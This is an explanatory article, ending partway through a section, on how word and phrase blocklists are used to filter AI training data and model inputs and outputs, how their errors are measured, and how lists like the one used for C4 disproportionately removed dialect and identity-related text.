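# Word and Phrase Blocklists in AI Safety and How They Fail

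## What a word blocklist is and how its errors are counted

A word blocklist is a list of words or phrases whose presence in a text triggers removal, blocking or review, whatever the context. Internet companies have used blocklists since the 1990s to keep obscenity out of sign-up forms, chat rooms and search results. AI developers now use them for tasks ranging from filtering the text a model learns from to stopping a company's chatbot from naming a competitor. Most of a blocklist's errors occur because the program only compares strings of characters and can't take into account what the writer meant.

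### Where developers put a list

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting text from a very large corpus. The corpus is too large for people to read, so developers clean it with programs, often using a word list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped every page that contained even one listed word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta counted "dirty words" to find adult websites that its lists of banned domains had missed.

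Developers also apply blocklists to finished models, with one list for the user's prompt and one for the model's output. Microsoft lets its cloud customers attach separate lists to each. If a prompt contains a listed term, the user gets an error message instead of an answer. If the output contains one, the answer stops at the match. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar filter with a ready-made profanity list, which it keeps updating, and room for 10,000 custom entries (*Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*).

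The harm a mistaken match does depends on what happens after the match. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) notes that discussion platforms rarely block posts automatically, and that when they do, they usually rely on a few hand-chosen terms known to cause trouble in one community. More commonly, the filter flags a post for human moderators, and the post stays public in the meantime. Training pipelines usually delete the matching text. An exception is one of the filters in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which sends any document with two or more listed terms to a classifier, a trained model that scores a whole text for some property instead of looking up single words.

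### Matching rules and the town of Scunthorpe

The loosest rule for matching a blocklist entry is substring matching, which flags the listed letters wherever they occur in sequence, even inside a longer word. In April 1996, Doug Blackie tried to register with the internet provider AOL and gave his home town as Scunthorpe, in the north of England. The registration program rejected the name because its second to fifth letters spell "cunt". According to RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list on the hazards of computer systems, Blackie found after discussions with AOL's staff in Dublin that the program would accept "Sconthorpe", and AOL announced that this would be the town's name from then on. Tedium (2016) reports that a spokeswoman told the local newspaper the company was working on a fix. Engineers still call a match inside a harmless word the Scunthorpe problem.

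Earlier filters had made the same kind of error. The moderator of RISKS Digest recalled some that had flagged "couples" and "xxx". Filters kept making it in later years. In May 2020, Dominic Cummings was the most discussed man in British politics, but Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept his name out of its trending topics for days. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* lists some of the misspellings that trended instead.

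Substring matching is still used because it catches words that people run together or hide inside longer strings. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The corpus's developers applied substring matching to web addresses, where adult sites may break up telltale words to escape detection. They used it only for words unlikely to appear in harmless addresses, such as "groupsex", and left out "ass" because it appears in "massachusetts".

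Whole-word matching requires a word boundary on both sides of the term. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* gives the example of banning "Hello". The assistant rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld" under substring matching, but only "Hello world" under whole-word matching. Whole-word matching therefore allows harmless words that contain a banned term, such as "Scunthorpe", but it also misses a banned term when a user deletes the space next to it. It also misses plurals and other inflected forms unless the list includes them.

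Phrases are narrower than words, so a match is usually more informative, but a small change of wording evades them. They can also block innocent text, as when a ban on "hard on" blocks an apology for having been hard on someone. A pattern, which programmers write as a regular expression, matches a set of related strings, such as "bomb" spelled with either the letter o or a zero. Each variant added to a pattern catches another disguised spelling, but a pattern loose enough to catch every disguise also matches innocent words.

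All of these rules treat one match as enough, but other filters count matches. The RefinedWeb developers put "sex", "webcam" and "escort" on a "soft" list and rejected an address only when two soft words appeared together, which, they write, helped to leave medical and legal content alone. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a more recent web corpus, similarly uses three lists: one for delimited words, one for strings anywhere in the address, and one that requires two matches. Together they removed less than 0.1% of a sample from a 2025 web crawl. A fixed minimum works adequately on short strings like web addresses, but it penalises long documents, since a textbook will eventually contain two matches for almost any list. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, avoided this by scoring density: they compiled names connected with chemical,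 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and measured how often these appeared relative to a document's length. Density scoring has the opposite weakness, because one dangerous page in a long report barely raises the score.

### Harmless uses and missing words

Better matching would have saved Scunthorpe. It does much less about two other failures, which concern meaning and not spelling.

One problem is that listed words can have harmless uses. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, reports removing every document that contained any word on a list of insults. It acknowledges that some of these words are ambiguous, such as "zak", which is also the ordinary Dutch word for a bag. Flagging or removing harmless text is called overblocking. Over-refusal is the related error in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

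How often listed terms are used harmlessly has to be measured. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), researchers took a lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, collected about 25,000 tweets containing at least one of them, and had three or more people label each tweet. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority. The labellers could also choose "offensive but not hate speech", so the same lexicon would look better as a filter for rude language in general, because a list's error rate depends on what it is supposed to find.

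String matching treats harmful and harmless uses of a word alike, and some groups of writers use listed words harmlessly more often than others. Identity terms, which name groups (such as "gay", "Muslim" or "transgender"), appear in abuse but also in the everyday writing of the people they name. A word that is a slur from one speaker may be a friendly form of address in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans and also called African American Language.

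The other failure is missing harmful text that contains no listed word. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, explains that lexicons miss so much hate speech because a great deal of it contains no slur. Some people avoid slurs on purpose. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) studied racists on Twitter who had agreed to use everyday words as code. Of 1,999 labelled tweets containing the code words, 1,048 were hateful and 951 were not. No blocklist can avoid both kinds of error here, because leaving the code words off misses all 1,048 hateful tweets, while including them also flags the other 951.

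Developers sometimes make a blocklist broad on purpose. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) used lists of 7 to 45 strings to keep generated datasets away from particular topics, and the list for drunk driving contained "car", "road" and "beer". Most sentences about cars have nothing to do with drinking, but the researchers were generating their own data and could accept losing harmless sentences.

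### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how a filter performs. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many harmless texts are flagged. When harmful text is rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because even a small share of the harmless texts can outnumber the harmful texts it flags.

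Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 5,000 harmful ones. A word list flags 98% of the harmful documents and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 54,650 | 945,350 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 98% and the false positive rate is 5%, but precision is only 4,900 divided by 54,650, or about 9%. About ten of every eleven documents that the list flags are harmless. If people review each flagged document for one minute, the work takes about 910 hours, including about 830 hours on harmless documents.

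In general, if p is the share of harmful texts in the corpus, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

With p at half a percent, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would add 100 true hits but leave precision at about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise precision to about 50%, and to reach 90% the list could flag only one in roughly 1,800 harmless documents. On a forum where a tenth of the posts are harmful, the same list would have a precision of about 68%, so precision measured on one body of text is a poor predictor of precision on another.

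The same arithmetic applies to any filter, however sophisticated. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) describes a classifier with precision and recall both around 82% on a test with roughly equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets. Its developers note that in real life there are likely thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. Those scores imply a false positive rate of about 18%, so with a thousand safe tweets for every hateful one, only about one flagged tweet in two hundred would be hateful. Errors are also common on text that resembles the target. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on a representative day of Twitter and found that as the ratio of merely offensive posts to hateful ones rose, more of the detectors' highest scores went to the merely offensive posts.

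Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides a blocklist's errors. The list in the example is right 95% of the time, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 99.5% of the time. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) shows the same problem in 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were labeled toxic. In this field, toxic means rude, hateful or sexual, with boundaries that differ between datasets. A filter built from the ten words that best predicted the label removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94% for removing nothing.

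Recall is also the hardest of these figures to check. A reviewer can measure precision by reading a sample of what the filter flagged, but measuring recall requires searching the documents it let through. In the worked example, the 100 missed documents lie among 945,350 others, so a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would expect to find about one. A high recall figure for rare material therefore comes either from reading a very large number of documents or from testing the list on an artificial collection in which harm was common.

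### Why lists persist, and the alternative

Word lists are still used despite such figures, largely because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared six ways of finding weapons-related text for removal before pretraining, and matching names was the cheapest. The method that scored best on their test documents relied on a large language model and was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. A list can also serve as a first pass. In the worked example, a slower classifier would then not have to process about 95% of the documents, though the 100 that the list missed would never reach it.

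Lists are also predictable. The same text always gets the same result, and anyone who can read the list can see why. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* treats this as a safeguard for free expression, because where detection may lead to punishment, the accused need a reason they can rebut. Lists are also quick to change. According to Microsoft's documentation, a new term takes effect in about five minutes, whereas correcting a classifier usually means collecting new examples and retraining it. A list does exactly what a company needs when the word itself is the problem, such as a slur or a rival's product name that the company does not want its assistant to print.

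The main alternative to a blocklist is to classify text with a trained model. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a classifier that splits prompts and answers into sentences, analyzes each word in relation to the others, and scores how likely each sentence is to contain harmful content. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy can be short. The one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) calls a prompt unsafe if it "requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions", so a historian's question about bombs could still be labeled safe.

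A guard model takes computing time to read each request, although less than it used to. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 57 milliseconds per request for a guard model with eight billion parameters, compared with 792 for an earlier model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 26 milliseconds for a much smaller model. Developers can run a blocklist alongside such a model, but the list may add little. When Chen and colleagues added their weapons names to a trained classifier, results did not consistently improve, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names.

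## The C4 web corpus and its list of bad words

The most studied blocklist in AI training is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), from the stock image company Shutterstock. Shutterstock used it to filter autocomplete suggestions in its search box, as well as recommendations. The list is public, and the company invites people to add to it. In a note to the list, Shutterstock admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives the test it applied: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The list covers 28 languages and regional variants, including Esperanto and Klingon.

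That is a reasonable test for a search box, because users who aren't offered "sex education" can type the phrase themselves and lose only a few seconds. Google's engineers later used the list to decide which web pages a language model would learn from, and they deleted the whole page if it contained a match.

### From search box to training corpus

The engineers were building T5, a language model that turns one text into another, for example a question into an answer. They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages that consists largely of menus, error messages and duplicated text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they cleaned it. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of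 computer code) and pages to which a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English. They also removed every page containing any word on Shutterstock's English list, which has over 400 entries. The resulting Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, has about 750 gigabytes of text.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the rule as deleting lines, but C4's makers wrote that they removed the whole page. A single listed word in a reader's comment could therefore remove an entire article. The engineers also derived T5's English vocabulary from the cleaned pages, where the listed words no longer occurred, so T5 splits "sex" into two pieces, "s" and "ex".

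The 2019 paper's only explanation for the choice is that offensive language was unlikely to help with the team's tasks. Will Orr, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), gives a fuller account from an interview with an unnamed creator of C4. According to this engineer, Google's lawyers would let the team publish only what it could build from public resources. That ruled out Google's own web crawl, and Google would not let the team release an exclusion list of its own either. None of the nine engineers on T5 was responsible for the data, and none felt able to decide what counted as acceptable web content, so they used a public list and left that decision to the people who had written it.

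The engineer called the list "the best bad option" and the filtering "bone-headed", and told Orr that the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection three years later, but if it is accurate, the list was chosen mainly because it already existed.

Some listed words also seem to have remained in C4. Orr cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in the corpus, although the word is on the list. A rule that deleted every page with a listed word would have removed them all. The word may have been added to the list after 2019, or the matching may have missed it.

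### What the list removed

Google released the code for building C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the code cost thousands of dollars. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, ran it and published the result. They also built a version using every filter except the word list, to show what the list had removed. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the size of both versions, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those by subtraction and division. A token here is a word or punctuation mark.

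| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word list (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. This is likely when a single match removes a page, since longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. Some of the difference may come from pornographic sites with very long pages.

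Dodge and colleagues had a program sort a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their distinctive vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

The list's vocabulary is mostly sexual, but less than a third of what it removed fell into sexual clusters. The other 69% can't be treated as the list's error rate, because some of those clusters contained hate speech, which C4's makers also wanted to remove, and a cluster's theme doesn't establish what each page contains.

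The auditors then looked at pages that mention particular groups of people. They wrote 22 search patterns for identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim", "Latina" and "European", and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

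This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the removal rate for pages containing the term to the removal rate for all pages. A term scores zero if the list removes pages containing it at the overall rate. The terms for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest scores, well above those for race and ethnicity.

Pornographic sites use several of these words as labels, so a high score doesn't prove that the removals were mistakes. The auditors therefore read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removals in the sample were what C4's makers wanted, but with so few pages, either figure could easily be off by more than ten percentage points.

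### African American English before and after the list

No one can tell from a scraped page who wrote it, so Dodge and colleagues studied dialect instead. They used a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets by linking the words in each tweet to census data on race and ethnicity for the place it came from. The detector estimates the probability that a text is in African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a remaining category. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most likely category.

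The list removed 42% of the African American English (AAE) pages and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned pages, compared with 6.2% of the White-aligned pages. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned, 0.09% were Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

It is tempting to connect the first and last of these figures and conclude that AAE is so rare in C4 because of the list. The removal rates show how much the list could have contributed. It left 58% of the AAE pages and 92.4% of all pages, so

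AAE share without the list = 0.07% × 0.924 / 0.58 ≈ 0.11%.

The list therefore reduced AAE from about one page in 900 to about one in 1,400. That is a heavy loss, but AAE was already very rare. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later ran the same detector over both versions and counted 447,032 AAE pages without the list and 280,604 with it. Their shares are also 0.11% and 0.07%, but their counts imply that the list removed 37% of AAE pages, slightly below the earlier 42%.

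Most of the scarcity of AAE must have arisen before the word list made any difference. C4's other rules had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and some of those rules may remove AAE more often than standard English. Language detectors tend to give AAE a lower probability of being English, and C4 kept only pages that scored at least 99%. Much everyday AAE also never reaches the open web, because people speak it or write it in private messages.

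All these figures depend on a detector built for tweets, and it performs poorly on web pages. Deas and colleagues recruited three speakers of AAE with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts that the detector had picked out of the two versions of C4. The judges found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts where the detector's probability of AAE was between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those where it was 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

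This weakens the 42% figure as a measure of what happened to ordinary writing in AAE. Pages of search terms and song lyrics may well contain more listed words than other pages. In the version made without the list, nearly 15% of the pages the detector labeled as AAE shared a run of eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics, compared with 12% in C4, so the list seems to have removed pages with lyrics somewhat more often. The detector can also miss AAE when it occurs inside a page written mostly in standard English.

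Other evidence in *Data Caricatures* still suggests that the list did affect the dialect. A separate program searched the pages for 17 grammatical constructions found in AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All of them were less frequent in C4 than in the version without the list. The missing "is" was the most common of the 17 in that version but not in C4, so the list changed the mix of AAE constructions a model would see as well as the amount.

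The AAE that remained after filtering was often of poor quality. The judges thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. They took most of these to be machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. They also rated 28.9% of the remaining AAE texts as inappropriate for a model to produce. Many of these contained listed words that the writer had respelled, such as "fuk", or partly hidden with asterisks. The rate was higher without the list, so the list did remove some unsuitable text. However, the judges agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, so the 28.9% is a rough figure.

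### What later corpora did instead

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build web corpora. They predicted that models trained on blocklist-filtered data would work badly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to test this.

The developers of many later models have not published enough to show whether they took the advice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds, including word rules, web-address lists, toxicity classifiers and hand-picked sources. They found no description of any such method for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The report on Google's Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without saying which. Stranisci and Hardmeier see a decline in openness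 after a short period in which developers published their filters. The discussion below therefore mainly covers open corpora.

Several developers of web datasets replaced the word list with a list of web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports making this change because word rules like C4's easily block medical and legal pages. Its filter combines a list of 4.6 million blocked domains with a score for suspicious words in the address, weighted by severity, and does not examine the text of the page. The developers also avoided toxicity classifiers because they feared adding new biases.

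Lists of web addresses also block harmless sites. The RefinedWeb team found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites on commonly used lists. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using a list that schools use to control internet access for a version of the OSCAR corpus. The list has about 3.7 million entries for adult content and includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. One such wrong entry can remove millions of harmless pages, while obscene pages on respectable sites get through.

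The best evidence on whether C4's word list was useful comes from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the AI company Hugging Face. Its developers had noticed that models trained on C4 did unusually well on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. To find out why, they applied C4's rules to the 2019 web snapshot used for C4, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The rules they name cover punctuation, short pages, curly brackets and boilerplate text, but not the word list. With these rules alone they matched C4's score, and the punctuation rule helped most. The word list apparently contributed nothing to C4's advantage, although HellaSwag doesn't test whether a model produces offensive text.

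FineWeb screens out adult sites by address. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that starts from FineWeb and so inherits the same screening. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses rules and a toxicity classifier, and DeepMind's MassiveText used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages. RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, but its pages come with labels showing which ones C4's rules and others would remove, so users can decide which to exclude.

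Developers who reuse C4 itself also inherit the list's filtering. Meta included C4 in the training data for the first Llama model, and Orr reports that it made up 12.5% of the corpus for Google's LaMDA.

Deas and colleagues measured the share of AAE in most of these corpora, so we can check whether those built without the word list contain more of it.

| Corpus | Main screening for offensive or low-quality pages | Share of pages labelled AAE |
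|---|---|---|
| C4 | Word list | 0.07% |
| C4 without the list | Other C4 rules only | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | Web addresses | 0.12% |
| Dolma | Rules and a toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | Web addresses, further quality rules | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | As FineWeb, plus a classifier for educational value | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama-v2 | Light filtering, labels only | 0.18% |

RefinedWeb and Dolma have about the share that C4 would have had without its list. FineWeb has less than half of C4's share, although it doesn't use the list. FineWeb-Edu has almost none. Its makers had a large language model grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades, and kept only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5. Everyday writing in any dialect would tend to score below that. Even RedPajama-v2, which has the least filtering, has a share below 0.2%, which is further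 evidence that most of the scarcity arises before any word list is applied. However, the corpora draw on different crawls, and only the comparison between the two versions of C4 isolates the effect of a single filter.

### Whether trained filters did better

Like word lists, filters that score the whole text can treat AAE unfairly. Deas and colleagues tested 16 trained filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2, half of which the detector had labeled AAE and half White-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAE pages lower scores on average, so a developer using them would be more likely to discard AAE. Two of the three exceptions were trained partly on Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAE.

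The test shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. The researchers compared average scores, but the number of pages a developer loses depends on the cut-off score they choose. The researchers also selected pages that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and in C4, human judges found AAE least often in that range. Some of the filters may have been giving lower scores to lists of search terms rather than to AAE.

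To reduce this problem, the researchers ran the filters on texts whose source they knew: transcripts of conversations between AAE speakers, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics, but web crawls contain few transcripts.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared word lists with trained filters more directly, by counting which people's mentions each removed. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, identified the people named in them, and matched the names to a database recording each person's gender and origin. They then ran seven filters on the samples. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

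| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
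| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list removed far more than any of the classifiers. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, while no classifier removed more than 0.9%. The loss would be larger in C4, because C4's makers removed the whole page containing a listed word, while the benchmark removed only the sentence.

Two of the classifiers had a larger relative gap between men and women than the list did. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, while the ratio was 3 for FastText and more than 4 for profanity-check. Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, flagged the groups at almost equal rates, but at the chosen cut-off it flagged only 459 sentences, compared with more than 2,000 for each of the others. Switching to a classifier would have kept most of the mentions that the list removed,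 but would not necessarily have closed the gap between men and women.

Part of that gap reflects what the filters are for. The occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily harmful. They had no human labels for which sentences were offensive, so the benchmark can't measure the precision or recall of any of the seven filters.

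The matched words give some idea of precision. The five most frequent for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were selected because they name a person, so "dick" must often have been the name Dick. For HateBase, a lexicon of hate speech, the benchmark used the version that *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* had already refined, but the five most frequent matches still included "married to" and "of white".

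The last two rows are for filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source. These filters removed far more text, but not offensive text in particular. The OpenWebText filter discarded 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that a word list or classifier had flagged. A developer who relied on such a filter to remove toxic text would end up with a corpus containing a larger share of it.

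### Word lists in other languages

Developers have applied the same approach to other languages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* notes that the makers of mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, again used the Shutterstock collection. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on an open model for French and other European languages, describes a pipeline that removed French, German, Spanish and Italian web pages containing toxic words. Its developers also filtered pages using a list of web addresses, so a page had to pass both filters.

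The Dutch model Fietje is an example of how a list can go wrong in a new language. *Fietje* prints the list its developer used, which contains sexual insults but also "idioot" (idiot), "verdomme" (damn) and "pleuritis". The last is there because the Dutch curse with the names of diseases, but it is also the ordinary medical term for pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs, so the filter would discard a hospital's page about it. Someone adapting an English list would be unlikely to check for this.

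The developer considered such losses acceptable because Fietje started from an existing model and needed only a limited amount of good Dutch text. A team training a model from scratch has less text to spare, especially in a small language. The developer planned to refine the list and add other measures, such as a classifier, for later versions.

*101 Billion Arabic Words Dataset* (2024) matches its word list against web addresses, then runs the addresses through a second program that applies rules beyond simple matching. An Arabic page is not removed for containing a listed word unless the word is in its address.

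Grammar affects how long a list has to be. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes the toxicity lists that Meta's researchers compiled in 200 languages for a translation system. The median list has 143 entries, but the Czech one has 2,534 and the Polish one 2,004, because words in those languages change their endings with case, number and gender. Under whole-word matching, a Czech list as short as the median would miss most forms of the words on it. The researchers chose lists partly because it is easy to explain why a list flags a text. Trained toxicity classifiers existed mostly for English and a few other languages.

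## What models learn when toxic text is removed before training

Dodge and colleagues only predicted how blocklist filtering would affect models. Other researchers have since trained models on filtered text, but they mostly used classifiers to filter it. Only two of the experiments below used word lists. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested the Shutterstock list alongside a classifier, and *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) tested a list adapted from one on Carnegie Mellon University's website.

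Longpre and colleagues found that word lists and classifiers both made models produce less toxic text and recognise it slightly less well, so the classifier experiments are still some evidence about word lists. They are a poorer guide to which subjects and groups a word list affects, because a classifier removes different documents. Two of the experiments started from C4, which had already been filtered with the Shutterstock list, so they show the effect of removing more toxic text after a word list has run, or of putting some back.

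### Costs to dialects and identity terms

Early work on detoxification mostly tried to correct finished models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters. None used a word list or removed text before pretraining. The method closest to data filtering trained the model further on comments that people had labeled non-toxic. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, and GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth method generates ten outputs and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

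The researchers measured the damage with perplexity. A language model assigns a probability p to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 62 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens. The table gives perplexities on four sets of tweets, with the increase over the original model in parentheses. The AAE tweets are equivalents of the non-toxic White-aligned ones, so the two sets cover the same subjects. The table omits the fourth method because it chooses among the model's outputs without changing the model's predictions.

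| Tweets | Original GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 (×3.2) | 160 (×2.3) | 202 (×2.9) |
| Non-toxic, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 (×2.5) | 133 (×2.1) | 95 (×1.5) |
| Non-toxic, AAE | 193 | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×2.2) | 328 (×1.7) |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority | 129 | 425 (×3.3) | 555 (×4.3) | 384 (×3.0) |

All three methods raised perplexity on harmless tweets mentioning a minority by a larger factor than on toxic tweets. In other words, they reduced the model's tendency to use words like "gay" and "Muslim" at least as much as its tendency to produce abuse.

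The result for AAE is less clear. Perplexity rose much more on AAE than on White-aligned English in absolute terms, and Xu and colleagues call the increase disproportionate. But GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was already three times that on White-aligned English, and the methods multiplied it by only slightly more than they did for White-aligned English. The gap grew when the researchers increased GeDi's strength. At the strongest setting they plotted, perplexity on AAE was almost 400 times that on White-aligned English. Crowdworkers compared the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect and also found that quality fell further on AAE, especially in staying on topic.

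Xu and colleagues blame the labeled comments that all four methods rely on. Labelers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse names the groups it targets, so the methods treat both the dialect and the groups' names as signs of toxicity.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the training data. They made three versions of C4, using Perspective to remove every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strictest limit left only 22% of the documents. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each version and had it continue the openings of web texts.

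For 87% of toxic openings, the model trained on ordinary C4 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The strictest filter reduced this to 41%. Using a second classifier to choose among up to four of the ordinary model's outputs reduced it to 31% without retraining.

C4's word list seems to have made little difference on this test. Of GPT-2's training documents, 4.3% were toxic, compared with 0.6% of C4's. GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 88% of toxic openings. With no opening to continue, the rates were 33% for GPT-2 and 16% for the C4 model. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but the model trained on word-filtered text had clearly still learned to continue abuse.

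Strict filtering raised the model's loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.9 on those most likely to be. The first increase raised perplexity by about a fifth, and the second multiplied it by about two and a half. Overall, the model predicted C4 text about as well as an ordinary model a third of its size. Loss also rose more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, which widened an existing gap. It rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors, which created a new gap, because the model had predicted both equally well before filtering. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the model had previously predicted better than those about European Americans.

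Welbl and colleagues also asked people to judge the outputs, and the judges agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. These errors matter for most of the results below, which rely on Perspective scores that human judges did not check.

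### Producing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a word list and a classifier. They rebuilt C4 without its word list and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions. One version used the Shutterstock list, and five used Perspective with cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.3, where 0.95 removes only the most toxic documents. They did the same with the Pile, a corpus that mixes web pages with books, research papers and code.

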